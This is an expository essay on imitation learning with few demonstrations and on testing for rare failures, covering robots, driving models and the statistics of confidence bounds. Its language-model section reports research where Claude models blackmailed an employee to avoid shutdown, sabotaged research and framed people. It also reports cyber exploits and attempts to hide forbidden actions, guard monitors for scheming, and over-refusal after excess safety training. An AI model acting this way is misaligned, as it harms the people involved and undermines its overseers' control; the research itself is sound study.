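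DAgger also depends on the important errors occurring while somebody is watching. Ai and colleagues started with policies that failed about three times in four, so most runs gave them something to correct. In the warehouse, 100 supervised runs have a 61% chance of containing no emergency.

Corrections help with errors that the policy's own driving leads to, such as drifting towards a rack. But the vehicle's driving doesn't make people step out, so letting the policy drive produces emergencies no faster than ordinary recording. The managers could combine the two methods by pushing the dummy out while the policy drives. That would reveal the policy's errors in emergencies, but again only in those that somebody thought to stage.

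### Generating demonstrations from recorded ones

Mandlekar, Nasiriany and colleagues (2023), in *MimicGen*, describe a system that turns about ten demonstrations of a robot task into 1,000. It first divides each recording into segments that each involve one object, such as grasping a mug and then placing it in a drawer. For a new scene with the objects in different places, it picks a recorded segment and moves the hand's path along with the object:

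T′ = O′ · O⁻¹ · T

Here T is the position and orientation of the robot's hand in the recording, O is the object's position and orientation in the recording, and O′ is the object's position and orientation in the new scene. If the mug is 20 centimetres further left in the new scene, the whole path shifts left by the same distance. The system joins the segments with straight-line movements and has the robot carry out the result, usually in simulation. It keeps the run only if the task succeeds.

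The table gives success rates for four of the simulated tasks. In the last two columns, both the generated data and the tests used new object positions.

| Task | Ten recordings | 1,000 generated, original positions | 1,000 generated, wider range | 1,000 generated, hardest range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting a square nut on a rod | 11% | 91% | 73% | 49% |
| Threading a needle | 19% | 98% | 61% | 38% |
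| Making coffee | 74% | 100% | 91% | 77% |
| Assembling three pieces | 1% | 82% | 63% | 13% |

These rates are somewhat too high, because Mandlekar and colleagues report the best result from several evaluations during training. But this bias is far too small to explain the improvement over training on ten recordings. On most of the tasks they compared, 200 generated demonstrations worked about as well as 200 human ones.

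The benefit of generating more demonstrations levels off, however. Success rose sharply between 200 and 1,000 generated demonstrations but hardly at all between 1,000 and 5,000. A large generated dataset can also be less varied than it appears. In one dataset for assembling gears, more than 850 of the 1,000 demonstrations came from three of the ten original recordings, because their movements were more likely to succeed when transferred.

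MimicGen assumes that the right movement depends on the position of one known object at a time, and that objects stay put unless the robot moves them. Mandlekar and colleagues say it is unlikely to work for tasks where motion matters more. A person who steps into the vehicle's path keeps walking, so a generator for the warehouse would also need a model of how people move.

Zhu and colleagues used recordings of common tasks to generate data for rare ones. They took the part of a recording in which a robot arm reaches for a common object, replaced that object with a rare one, and added the result to the training data. The average success rate over ten simulated tasks rose from 26.5% to 36.1%. On a real arm, with only 4 to 20 demonstrations per task, it rose from 39% to 54%. The method assumes the arm should reach for both objects in the same way. In a warehouse, one could similarly insert an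 image of a person into recordings of the vehicle stopping for a pallet. This would assume the vehicle should stop for both in the same way.

### Synthetic camera views of rare driving scenes

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different shortage, that of multi-camera footage. Ordinary dashboard cameras film many rare events, but a driving policy may need views from several cameras. The system estimates the car's path from the front video and generates the missing side and rear views. It still needs real front-camera footage of the rare event.

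To test the synthetic views, Liu and colleagues retrained Alpamayo R1, a large driving model, on different mixtures of data. They then let it drive in simulations of rare scenes, including roadworks and complex intersections.

| Additional training data | Collision rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 0.534 |
| 10,000 ordinary runs | 11.1% | 0.716 |
| Ordinary runs and rare scenes, all views real | 0% | 0.764 |
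| Ordinary runs and rare scenes, some views synthetic | 0% | 0.748 |
| The same with real views, plus Waymo's rare scenes | 5.6% | 0.736 |
| The same with synthetic views, plus Waymo's rare scenes | 5.6% | 0.748 |

Real and synthetic views gave the same collision rates, but these percentages come from very few scenes. Liu and colleagues write that they tested 53 events, with two runs of each. The percentages fit about 18 scenes much better, since 11.1% is 2 in 18 and 5.6% is 1 in 18. If so, adding rare scenes removed two collisions, which could easily be chance. With no collisions in 18 independent scenes, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate would be 15%, and even with 53 scenes it would be 5.5%.

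The one collision that returned with Waymo's data happened at a complex intersection. Liu and colleagues suggest that those data matched the test scenes poorly. NVIDIA's rare scenes, which they used in every mixture with rare data, included 62 examples of a worker or police officer directing traffic, while Waymo's included none. The mismatch is a plausible explanation, but one collision isn't enough to confirm it.

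### Starting from a model trained on other data

Pretraining could help with rare events because the number of examples grows with the dataset. A million runs with the warehouse's hazard rate would contain about 5,000 emergencies. A model trained on those runs might need only a few local demonstrations to learn the controls and the building's layout. This assumes that the broad data contain similar emergencies and that the same response is right for both, which would not be true at the site with the unsecured loads.

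Zhu and colleagues pretrained their network on LIBERO-90, a set of 90 other simulated tasks, before training it on their unbalanced dataset. On the four tasks with only five to eight demonstrations each, it succeeded in 6 of 360 test runs. For pushing a plate, however, nine demonstrations worked nearly as well as 39 (success rates of 26% and 29%). So pretraining on related tasks did not make a handful of demonstrations sufficient in general, though some movements may need very few.

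Larger pretrained models have also needed substantial extra data. When Ai and colleagues trained π0.5, the large robot model, on the initial demonstrations for their four household tasks, it succeeded in 15 of 100 tests. Another 100 demonstrations per task raised this to 66, and corrections raised it to 96.

Neither experiment trained the same network with and without pretraining, so neither shows how many demonstrations pretraining saves. To measure that, engineers would have to train both versions on, say, 5, 10 and 50 demonstrations and score common and rare situations separately.

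Alpamayo R1's results in rare situations are more encouraging. Most of the drop in its collision rate, from 58.8% to 11.1%, came from training on 10,000 randomly chosen runs, before Liu and colleagues added any rare scenes on purpose. The model may already have learned much of what it needed and lacked only training with the cameras and controls. But random driving data can also contain rare events, and the model collided in more than half of the rare scenes before this training.

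### Whether copies of ten recordings add anything new

One objection to generated data is that 1,000 copies of ten recordings vary only in the ways somebody programmed. MimicGen can move a mug or replace it with a similar one, but it can't produce a decision that no demonstrator made. A thousand copies of two emergencies could vary the person's distance and speed without including someone who drops a box and turns back to pick it up.

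*RE4* (Chawla and Shome, 2026) gives some support to this objection. Chawla and Shome cite researchers who argue that some advanced robot policies largely memorise their demonstrations and replay the nearest one. Their own method does this explicitly, by finding the most similar recorded moment, shifting the recorded movement to the object's current position and replaying it. They report that it matched or outperformed the policies they compared it with, including on tasks from MimicGen. If so, much of the benefit of generated demonstrations may come from the single rule that the movement should follow the object.

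That rule can still help a lot, because a policy trained on ten recordings may not learn it. In three of the tasks in the table, one object never moved in the original recordings. Policies trained on generated data in which it did move succeeded in 61% to 73% of tests over the wider range of positions. A policy trained on generated demonstrations with a mug that was not in the human recordings succeeded in 91% of tests with that mug.

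The gain was smaller on a real robot arm. With the objects spread over a large area, policies trained on generated data succeeded in 36% of tests at stacking blocks and 14% at making coffee. Policies trained on the ten original recordings never succeeded, even in the small area where a person had recorded them. A more flexible policy trained on the same generated data raised the stacking result to 76%, so the learning method was part of the reason for the low success rate.

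In all these tests, though, the generator had been set up to produce the new conditions. The tests show that a known rule can extend a few recordings to new positions and objects, but the objection still applies to changes that nobody programmed. If the managers had ten recorded emergencies, they could generate copies from nine, train the policy on those and check its response to the tenth, which would differ from the others in ways that nobody had chosen.

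## Teaching language models rare conduct from few examples

Developers also train language models on demonstrations, in this case written ones. A language model is a neural network that repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. After training it on a vast amount of ordinary text, developers *fine-tune* it, which means training it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a transcript containing a request and a good response, and training makes that response more probable given the request. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the observation, the next token as the action, and whoever wrote the response as the demonstrator.

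High-stakes situations are rare in these transcripts because most of the transcripts cover ordinary conversations. When Anthropic trained its Claude 4 models in 2025, nearly all of its training against harmful behaviour used chats in which the model had no tools. The models therefore had almost no demonstrations of how to behave when working alone with access to a company's email.

Small samples also limit safety tests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that these tests usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a model gets through 1,000 independent test queries without a failure, the rule of three still puts the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate at about 0.3%, or three million failures in a billion queries.

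### Training on cases like the test

In 2025, Anthropic published a set of fictional dilemmas in which models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly. In the best-known one, a model that handles a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026), Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96% of trials.

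Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared several ways to train this behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Their test averaged results from three dilemmas: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first had Claude generate thousands of similar dilemmas and trained on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had behaved well, but this barely helped.

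The researchers then generated new responses by instructing Claude to consider rules and norms carefully and be open about uncertainty. They deleted these instructions before training. In the new responses, Claude more often explained why the bad option was wrong instead of just ignoring it, and training on these responses worked much better.

In the third kind of dataset, "difficult advice", the user faced the dilemma rather than the model. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the model gave advice in line with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and act.

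| Training data added | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good conduct with reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger dataset | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice dataset also did best on a separate automated audit, which covers a much wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it removes the symptom that would have revealed a problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

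Documents that describe good conduct also helped, although they are not demonstrations. The researchers trained a model on texts about the constitution and fictional stories about well-behaved AIs before fine-tuning it on ordinary chats. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not written to address blackmail. In a separate experiment, models trained first on such documents kept their advantage through later reinforcement learning.

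### Variety or better answers

These results are evidence against relying on the number of examples. Nearly tripling the set of similar dilemmas lowered misbehaviour in the test from 3% to 1% but did not improve the audit results. The case for variety is less clear, because the advice dataset differs from the others in more than its situations. Claude also reviewed each of its responses in that dataset against the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it. Without this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. So moving the dilemma from the model to the user achieved little by itself, and the quality of the answers seems to have mattered more.

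The comparison of similar dilemmas with and without reasons supports this, since the situations were of the same kind and the model behaved well in both datasets. Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of these measurements with exactly 8,000 transcripts per dataset. A written answer can include a reason that applies to other situations, whereas the warehouse vehicle's log of steering and braking doesn't record why the operator braked.

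The advice dataset needed only about 1/28 as many tokens as the largest set of dilemmas. The difference in the number of demonstrations is likely to be smaller, because a chat is probably shorter than a transcript in which a model works through many emails.

Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the effect of variety. It kept the users' messages fixed in a set of reinforcement-learning tasks but added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model didn't need. Results on the dilemmas improved slightly faster. But the dilemmas also involve tools, so the added descriptions may have helped by making training look more like the test.

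### What Anthropic's own tests leave open

Kutasov and colleagues strengthened their evidence by choosing models pretrained before the blackmail scenario was published, so the models could not have recognised it. Anthropic reports perfect scores for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, but these newer models may have been trained on descriptions of the scenario, which makes their scores weaker evidence.

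The dilemmas were not a fully independent test, though, because the researchers compared many versions of the training data on the same three dilemmas. The best score is therefore probably somewhat inflated. Three dilemmas is also a small sample. Even if they were a random sample of kinds of temptation and a model always resisted all three, it could still give in to up to 63% of kinds (95% upper bound), however often the researchers repeated each dilemma.

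The audit is broader, but Anthropic designed it and ran it on its own models. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested scenarios and that other developers might get different results.

Seven months later, a colleague was less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training (training meant to give a model good aims and conduct) often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reports that Claude and other systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues claim only that some kinds of training carry over, but together they suggest that the success with Claude Sonnet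 4 is not yet typical.

### Experiments by other groups

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a less favourable result. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well in fictional scenarios, and another on the same number about AIs choosing badly. A third copy got neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning.

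On multiple-choice questions about scenarios like those in the documents, the three copies ranked as expected. In more realistic chats, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well on most tests, and neither did worse than the copy without documents. On one chat benchmark, the copy trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the models acted as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

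OpenAI's experiment shows that 340 million tokens about good conduct can have almost no effect outside situations like those they describe. This tempers Anthropic's result but doesn't contradict it, because OpenAI's documents all described one kind of scenario, whereas Anthropic mixed many kinds of text about one named character. OpenAI also left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

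Varying the kinds of misconduct in training has had mixed results as well. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) studied guard models, which read conversations and flag bad behaviour by another model. It compared one guard trained on six additional kinds of misconduct with six guards trained on one of those kinds each, counting a conversation as flagged if any of the six flagged it. Each test used a seventh kind. The guard with varied training was reliably better at catching scheming, but for other kinds of misconduct it was no better and sometimes worse. This is a demanding comparison, because six guards have six chances to catch each case. The study also tested recognising misconduct, which may be easier or harder to learn than avoiding it.

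More examples can also do harm. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning made models refuse harmless requests. A warehouse vehicle trained mostly on emergencies might similarly brake for harmless things such as shadows.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a project in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reports the most positive recent result. AI agents proposed training methods and data for ten known failures, such as deception and flattery, and tested them on public benchmarks. The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. So training can carry over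 well when somebody has already identified the failure and can measure it, but the agents would have no score to improve for a rare failure that no benchmark covers.

### Forecasting failures that the tests are too small to show

Even without better training, developers could benefit from knowing how often a model will fail in use. For each test query, Jones and colleagues measure the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, called its *elicitation probability*, p. This gives more information than recording a pass or a failure, since a model may refuse a dangerous request almost every time but answer it once in 10,000 attempts.

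The method first estimates p for every test query, either by sampling many answers or by calculating how probable the model makes a particular harmful sentence. It then converts each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Finally, it takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, and a is negative. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts that for many distributions the far tail is close to such a line. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n gives the score that one query in n should exceed:

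Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

The paper prints a minus sign before b in this last formula, which doesn't follow from the fitted line. The formula means that −ln p for the riskiest of n queries falls as a power of n.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability p of 0.01%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 0.1%. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 100,000 will have a probability of about 2%, and the riskiest in a million about 5%. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably have seen no failures.

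To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a Claude model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to predict what would happen with 10,000 or more. They also tested how 100,000 sets of instructions affected a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into factors, so 10 means a typical forecast was ten times too high or too low. The last column shows the errors of a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

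| Quantity forecast | Tail fit | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous substances: risk of the riskiest query | 50 | 250 |
| Dangerous substances: share of queries above a risk threshold* | 6 | 11,000 |
| Dangerous substances: chance of any harmful answer* | 20 | 320 |
| Misaligned choices: risk under the riskiest instructions | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| Misaligned choices: share of instructions that cause them | 11 | 13,000 |

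*From 1,000 test queries.

The tail fit is clearly better, but a factor of 50 is a large error. That error comes from a minority of very bad forecasts, since 72% were within a factor of ten. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so absolute errors averaged less than two percentage points. About a third of the forecasts were too low, and underestimates are the dangerous errors.

The errors for misaligned choices are small partly because some cases are easy. Developers need a forecast when no instructions in the test set have made the misaligned answer more likely than not. In those cases, the average error was 14 percentage points, compared with 18 for the simpler method.

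All these forecasts assume that queries in real use come from the same distribution as the test queries. This was true in the experiments because both came from the same pool. Jones and colleagues point out that the distribution can shift in practice, as attackers adapt their queries to the model and users find new applications. They also checked forecasts only up to 1,000 times the number of queries they had tested, whereas going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a factor of a million.

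Even without a shift, the ten highest scores may come from the wrong part of the distribution. Suppose one query in 100,000 is of a special kind that nearly always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing none, in which case the line would fit only the riskiest ordinary queries. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a test set may be too small to include the extreme tail.

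*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the worst risk among the rest, and reports reliable results. But the queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. If the split ignored this, nearly every original had paraphrases on both sides, so the result is weak evidence about new kinds of query. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains agents so that a small set of tasks is enough to forecast their worst cases. It also assumes that the tasks used for the forecast resemble those in deployment, since during training it splits each set of tasks at random into a small part for the forecast and a large part that stands in for deployment.

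### Who the demonstrators are

Claude wrote the dilemmas, the requests for advice and the responses in the experiments of Kutasov and colleagues, so ten thousand transcripts can have a single demonstrator. If the intraclass correlation were 0.1, as assumed for the warehouse operators, the design effect would mean that any number of transcripts from one author gives no more evidence about the responses of good authors in general than ten transcripts by ten different authors.

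Developers want a model with one consistent character, so they may not need the dataset to represent authors in general. A single careful author can provide that consistency more easily than a thousand people who disagree. The greater danger is that one author's errors and omissions recur throughout the dataset. If Claude writes all 10,000 transcripts, any kind of dilemma it overlooks will be missing from every one.

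Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the advice dataset because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to the misbehaviour they wanted to remove. They got worse results when they selected training transcripts with the model that normally scores Claude's answers than with a judge that simply checked for good conduct. They believe the scoring model, like Claude itself, was poor at judging what was right in these dilemmas.

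They also tried to make the texts more varied. For the documents about the constitution, Claude first listed about a hundred types of text, then split these into several thousand subtypes and wrote several documents for each. The instructions banned names that Claude used too often, such as Chen and Sarah, and in the guidance for the chat data they complained that too many system prompts began with "You are". Such rules remove only the habits that somebody has noticed. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) built its most varied dataset by having a model rewrite safe answers in ten styles, including witty and poetic, which changes the wording but not the decision to refuse.

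The same issue affects tests. Claude models wrote the queries and instructions that Jones and colleagues used to test Claude models, so the forecasts describe risks from the kinds of query that Claude tends to write. A held-out demonstrator test would help here too, in which developers train on dilemmas from one author and test on dilemmas from people or models that didn't contribute to the training data. To separate the effect of the number of authors from that of the number of examples, they could compare 10,000 transcripts by one author with 1,000 by each of ten authors, and have the same reviewer check all of them.

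## Testing a trained policy and stating what the tests support

Suppose a warehouse vehicle does everything perfectly except brake for people, and so fails in one run in 200. It has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of completing 100 ordinary test runs without a failure. If it does, the managers could correctly say, with 95% confidence, that it fails in at most 3% of runs.

A single staged emergency with a dummy would reveal this vehicle's failure. Showing that a vehicle is reliable takes more tests. To be 95% confident that it handles at least 95% of such emergencies, the managers need 59 staged emergencies without a failure, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 5%. They need 93 if they plan to allow one failure, and 124 if they plan to allow two. Waiting for 59 natural emergencies would take about 11,800 runs.

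Staged tests also help to establish an upper limit on the overall failure rate. If people step out in one run in 200 and the vehicle mishandles at most 5% of these events, the events cause at most one failure in 4,000 runs. Ordinary testing would need about 12,000 runs without a failure to support the same limit.

### Confidence and tightness

A lower bound of 0% on a policy's success rate is always correct but useless. Vincent and colleagues therefore judge a bound by its tightness as well as its confidence. They measure tightness by how far the bound falls below the true success rate on average, using the true rate that makes this average shortfall largest. Choosing any two of confidence, tightness and the number of runs determines the third.

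Their bound for success-or-failure tests is as tight as possible at a given confidence. For k successes, it is the success rate p at which

P(fewer than k successes) + U · P(exactly k successes) = 0.95

where U is a random number between 0 and 1. Setting U to zero gives the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is slightly less tight.

The random number makes this bound a poor choice for a safety claim. After 50 successes in 50 runs, Clopper–Pearson gives a lower bound of 94.2%. The randomised bound can fall anywhere from 94.2% to 100%, and it is 100% whenever U exceeds 0.95. One tester in twenty with this record would therefore report that the vehicle never fails. The method is still right in 95% of repetitions, but the decision to run a vehicle near people should not depend on a random number.

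If each run has a score, such as the distance left between the vehicle and the dummy, Vincent and colleagues bound the whole distribution of scores by adding the same margin to the observed share of runs at or below each score. A margin of √(−ln α / 2n) is enough, where n is the number of runs and α is 5% for 95% confidence. For 50 runs, the margin is 17 percentage points. If the vehicle stopped more than half a metre away in all 50, the managers could say with 95% confidence that it stops within half a metre in at most 17% of emergencies.

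If the limit of half a metre had been chosen before testing, the ordinary bound would have been 5.8%. The whole-distribution margin is wider because it covers every possible distance at once. Narrowing it to 5 percentage points takes about 600 runs, compared with 59 for one limit chosen in advance. The whole-distribution bound is useful for seeing how a policy performs in general, but using it to bound a rare failure takes many more runs.

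### Testing in new conditions

Vincent and colleagues tested a robot that had learned, with nothing else on the table, to pour ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 4 of 50 runs with another red object in view and in 38 of 50 with only objects of other colours, giving lower bounds of 3.5% and 64.1% on its success rate. The Clopper–Pearson method gives nearly the same bounds, about 3% and 64%. A user who needs a 60% success rate could accept the robot when the other objects are not red, but not when one of them is.

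The researchers had predicted which setting would cause trouble, but such predictions are unreliable. In their simulated tasks, recolouring a can and the floor made one policy perform much worse, while turning a cube blue hardly affected another. They conclude that, without assumptions about the change, the only way to know how a policy performs in new conditions is to test it there.

### How many runs researchers use

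Most robotics experiments are too small for claims this precise. Of the 113 papers on robot hands that Abuelsamen surveyed, 89 report tests on a real robot, and 19 of those do not give the number of runs. Among the 39 that give a number per task or condition, the median is 15 runs and the most common number is 10. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark that also uses 10 runs per task, warns that with so few runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way. It recommends at least 100 runs for claims about a single task, which reduces the margin to about 10 points.

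*A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes a better way to test. A team at the Toyota Research Institute ran each policy 50 times per task and condition on real robots. The testers didn't know which policy was in control. They tried all the policies from one starting arrangement, in random order, before moving to the next arrangement, so that a change in lighting would affect every policy about equally. An overlay on the camera image helped them put the objects back in the same places.

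### Stopping early

Fixing the number of runs can waste effort when the answer is obvious early, but stopping or continuing at will invalidates the bound. Suppose the managers plan 59 staged emergencies, extend the test to 93 if they see one failure, and extend it to 124 if they see a second. Each test length would be valid on its own if chosen in advance. But with these extensions, a vehicle that mishandles exactly 5% of emergencies has a 9.3% chance of passing, nearly twice the intended 5%.

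Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, describe a test that compares two policies and allows early stopping. The evaluator chooses a maximum number of runs and spreads the permitted 5% risk of a false conclusion evenly over them. After each pair of runs, the evaluator may stop if the difference between the policies is large enough to keep the total risk within the share allotted so far. The evaluator calculates these stopping points in advance, accounting for all earlier chances to stop.

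The number of runs saved depends on how much the policies' success rates differ. In a towel-folding task, one policy succeeded in 56% of 50 runs and a better-trained one in 92%. The new test would have detected this difference after 19 to 23 runs of each policy, depending on the maximum number of runs chosen. When two policies for putting a carrot on a plate succeeded in 68% and 76% of runs, 100 runs of each were not enough to tell them apart.

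Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extend early stopping to graded scores, such as the share of subtasks completed. The evaluator starts with X = 1 and multiplies it after each pair of runs by

1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀)

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, between 0 and 1. The number ξ, also between 0 and 1, sets how much the next pair counts, and the evaluator must choose it before seeing that pair. If the new policy is no better, X doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair and stop when X reaches 20. With ξ = 1, five clear wins in a row would be enough, but a single clear loss would reduce X to zero for good.

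The paper's proof limits only how often the test favours a new policy that is no better. But the paper states this guarantee as a limit on the probability that the new policy is no better, given that the test favoured it. This is the misreading of confidence discussed earlier, since such a probability requires a prior.

On data from the Toyota team, comparing two policies on five real-robot tasks took 500 runs with a fixed plan, 376 with early stopping on success or failure, and 286 with the new method, which uses early stopping on graded scores. An older method for graded scores needed only 260, so the savings come mainly from grading and early stopping rather than from the new formula.

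However, comparing policies is a poor way to find rare failures. A vehicle that brakes for people and one that never does get the same results until someone steps out. At a 5% significance level, a simple one-sided comparison needs at least five differences, all in the same direction. That takes about 1,000 ordinary runs of each vehicle, or five staged emergencies. Graded scores could hide the problem if avoiding a person counted as only one subtask among many. The better of the two policies may also still not be good enough to use.

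### Eight gallbladders

In *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a robot trained by imitation learning completed part of a gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, without human help. The gallbladders were outside the body, and the robot had not trained on any of them.

Eight successes in eight attempts put the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate at 0.05^(1/8), or 69%. The result is compatible with a robot that fails on almost one gallbladder in three. Showing a success rate of at least 95% at the same confidence level would require 59 gallbladders without a failure, and showing at least 99% would require 299.

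The operation consists of 17 shorter tasks, such as placing a clip or making a cut. Counting each task separately gives 136 successes, but it doesn't raise the lower bound for a whole operation. If the tasks were independent and equally difficult, the lower bound for a single task would be 97.8%, but a successful operation requires all 17, and 0.978¹⁷ is 69% again. The tasks also depend on one another, since a badly placed clip affects the next cut, so even the bound for a single task is doubtful.

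The size of the training set depends on whether one counts demonstrations or gallbladders. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports about 13,188 normal demonstrations and 5,155 demonstrations of recovering from an error, but these came from 34 gallbladders, or about 540 demonstrations per gallbladder. To reuse the tissue, the demonstrators used clips that didn't lock and closed the scissors fully only in the last repetition.

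Two research assistants trained by a surgical resident gave all the demonstrations, and one of them supplied 94% of the recordings. By the formula for unequal weights, that is equivalent to about 1.1 equally represented demonstrators. The data can therefore show little about how surgeons in general perform the operation.

Hansen and colleagues also excluded about 10% of gallbladders from the recordings because of their anatomy, for instance when the artery crossed the duct. If they applied the same rule to the test, its results don't cover such cases. If the robot failed on all of them, the lower bound on its success rate for gallbladders in general would fall from 69% to 62%. Even without exclusions, a random sample of eight gallbladders would have a 43% chance of containing no abnormal ones.

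The robot performed only the clipping and cutting, which come after somebody has dissected the tissue to expose the duct and artery. Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) accurately describes this as a portion of the surgery, despite its title. ZME Science reports that the robot removed the gallbladders and quotes a member of the team calling the work "really a full procedure".

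The evidence supports Kim and colleagues' claim of "step-level autonomy". A robot that usually failed would be very unlikely to succeed eight times in a row, so the result shows that imitation can produce a long and delicate sequence of actions. It doesn't show how often the robot would injure a patient, whose tissue moves with each breath and bleeds.

### From test runs to a broad claim

Suppose the warehouse vehicle passes all 59 staged emergencies, and the managers announce that it brakes safely for people in at least 95% of cases, wherever it works. This conclusion needs five premises:

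1. The runs were independent.
2. They came from the population that the claim covers.
3. The testers fixed their plan in advance.
4. They noticed every failure.
5. They sampled people, sites and hazards as well as runs.

Failures often come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, list several reasons, such as conditions that stay difficult for a while or an error that corrupts the software's memory. They use a model in which the chance of failure depends on whether the previous run failed. Suppose the vehicle mishandles 5% of emergencies overall, but 80% of those that come straight after a failure, perhaps because low sun blinds the camera for part of the day. Its chance of passing 59 runs in a row is then 51%, compared with 5% if runs failed independently. Bringing that chance down to 5% would take about 280 runs.

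Testers can reduce clustering by spreading the runs over different days and restarting the software between them. Salako and Zhao include any remaining doubt about clustering in the calculation, using the conservative Bayesian method described earlier. With this method, a record without failures can sometimes give less confidence than a record with a few, presumably because isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

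The premise about the population can easily be false. In the ice-pouring test, the success rate was 76% in one setting and 8% in another that differed only by one red object, and no confidence bound calculated from the first setting could have predicted the drop. Simulated runs are also a different population from real ones. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated runs and 47 of 50 real runs of the same task. That simulation underestimated the real success rate, but another could overestimate it.

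The remedy is to list the conditions that the claim covers and draw each run's conditions from that list at random. For the carrot task, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues drew the carrot's position and any distracting objects at random, with set probabilities. No list includes everything that happens in a warehouse, so testers should state the list with the claim, and the managers should check whether the vehicle later meets conditions outside it.

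When engineers repair a fault partway through a test, the repaired vehicle deserves a new test. But if the repairs achieve nothing and the engineers restart after every failure, a vehicle that mishandles 5% of emergencies will eventually pass, after about 390 runs on average. The managers can prevent this by limiting the number of attempts in advance and dividing the 5% risk of wrongly passing such a vehicle among the attempts. With five attempts at 1% each, every attempt needs 90 runs without a failure instead of 59.

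Testers also make mistakes when scoring. The Toyota team had other people recheck about 27% of nearly 2,700 real-robot runs, and the recheckers disagreed with the original verdict on success in 2.31% of the runs they checked. That error rate hardly matters when comparing success rates of 50% and 80%, but it could undermine a claim that fewer than 1% of runs fail. If the warehouse's testers noticed only four in five failures, 59 runs with no recorded failure would give an upper bound of 6.2% instead of 5%, and the managers would need 74 such runs to get back to 5%.

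It is easier to score whether a robot hit a dummy than how neatly it folded a towel, but near misses are no easier to score. A contact sensor on the dummy and a log of the robot's smallest distance from it would remove most of the need for judgement. If two reviewers still disagree, the cautious choice is to count the run as a failure.

The last premise is the hardest to satisfy. Fifty-nine runs with one dummy in one aisle test only one person, one site and one hazard. A claim about people in general needs dummies that copy the build, clothing and walk of many randomly chosen people. A claim about new sites needs tests at many sites, and very few companies can test in 59 warehouses before selling a vehicle.

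The company may need to support a claim about only one building at a time. Staging 59 emergencies takes only about two hours, so it could repeat the test at each site before the vehicle starts work there. The same approach works for hazards that someone can name, at 59 runs each, although twenty hazards would take 1,180 runs. No list of hazards is complete, so the company has to list the emergencies it tested instead of making a claim about "emergencies" in general.

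### Matching claims to evidence

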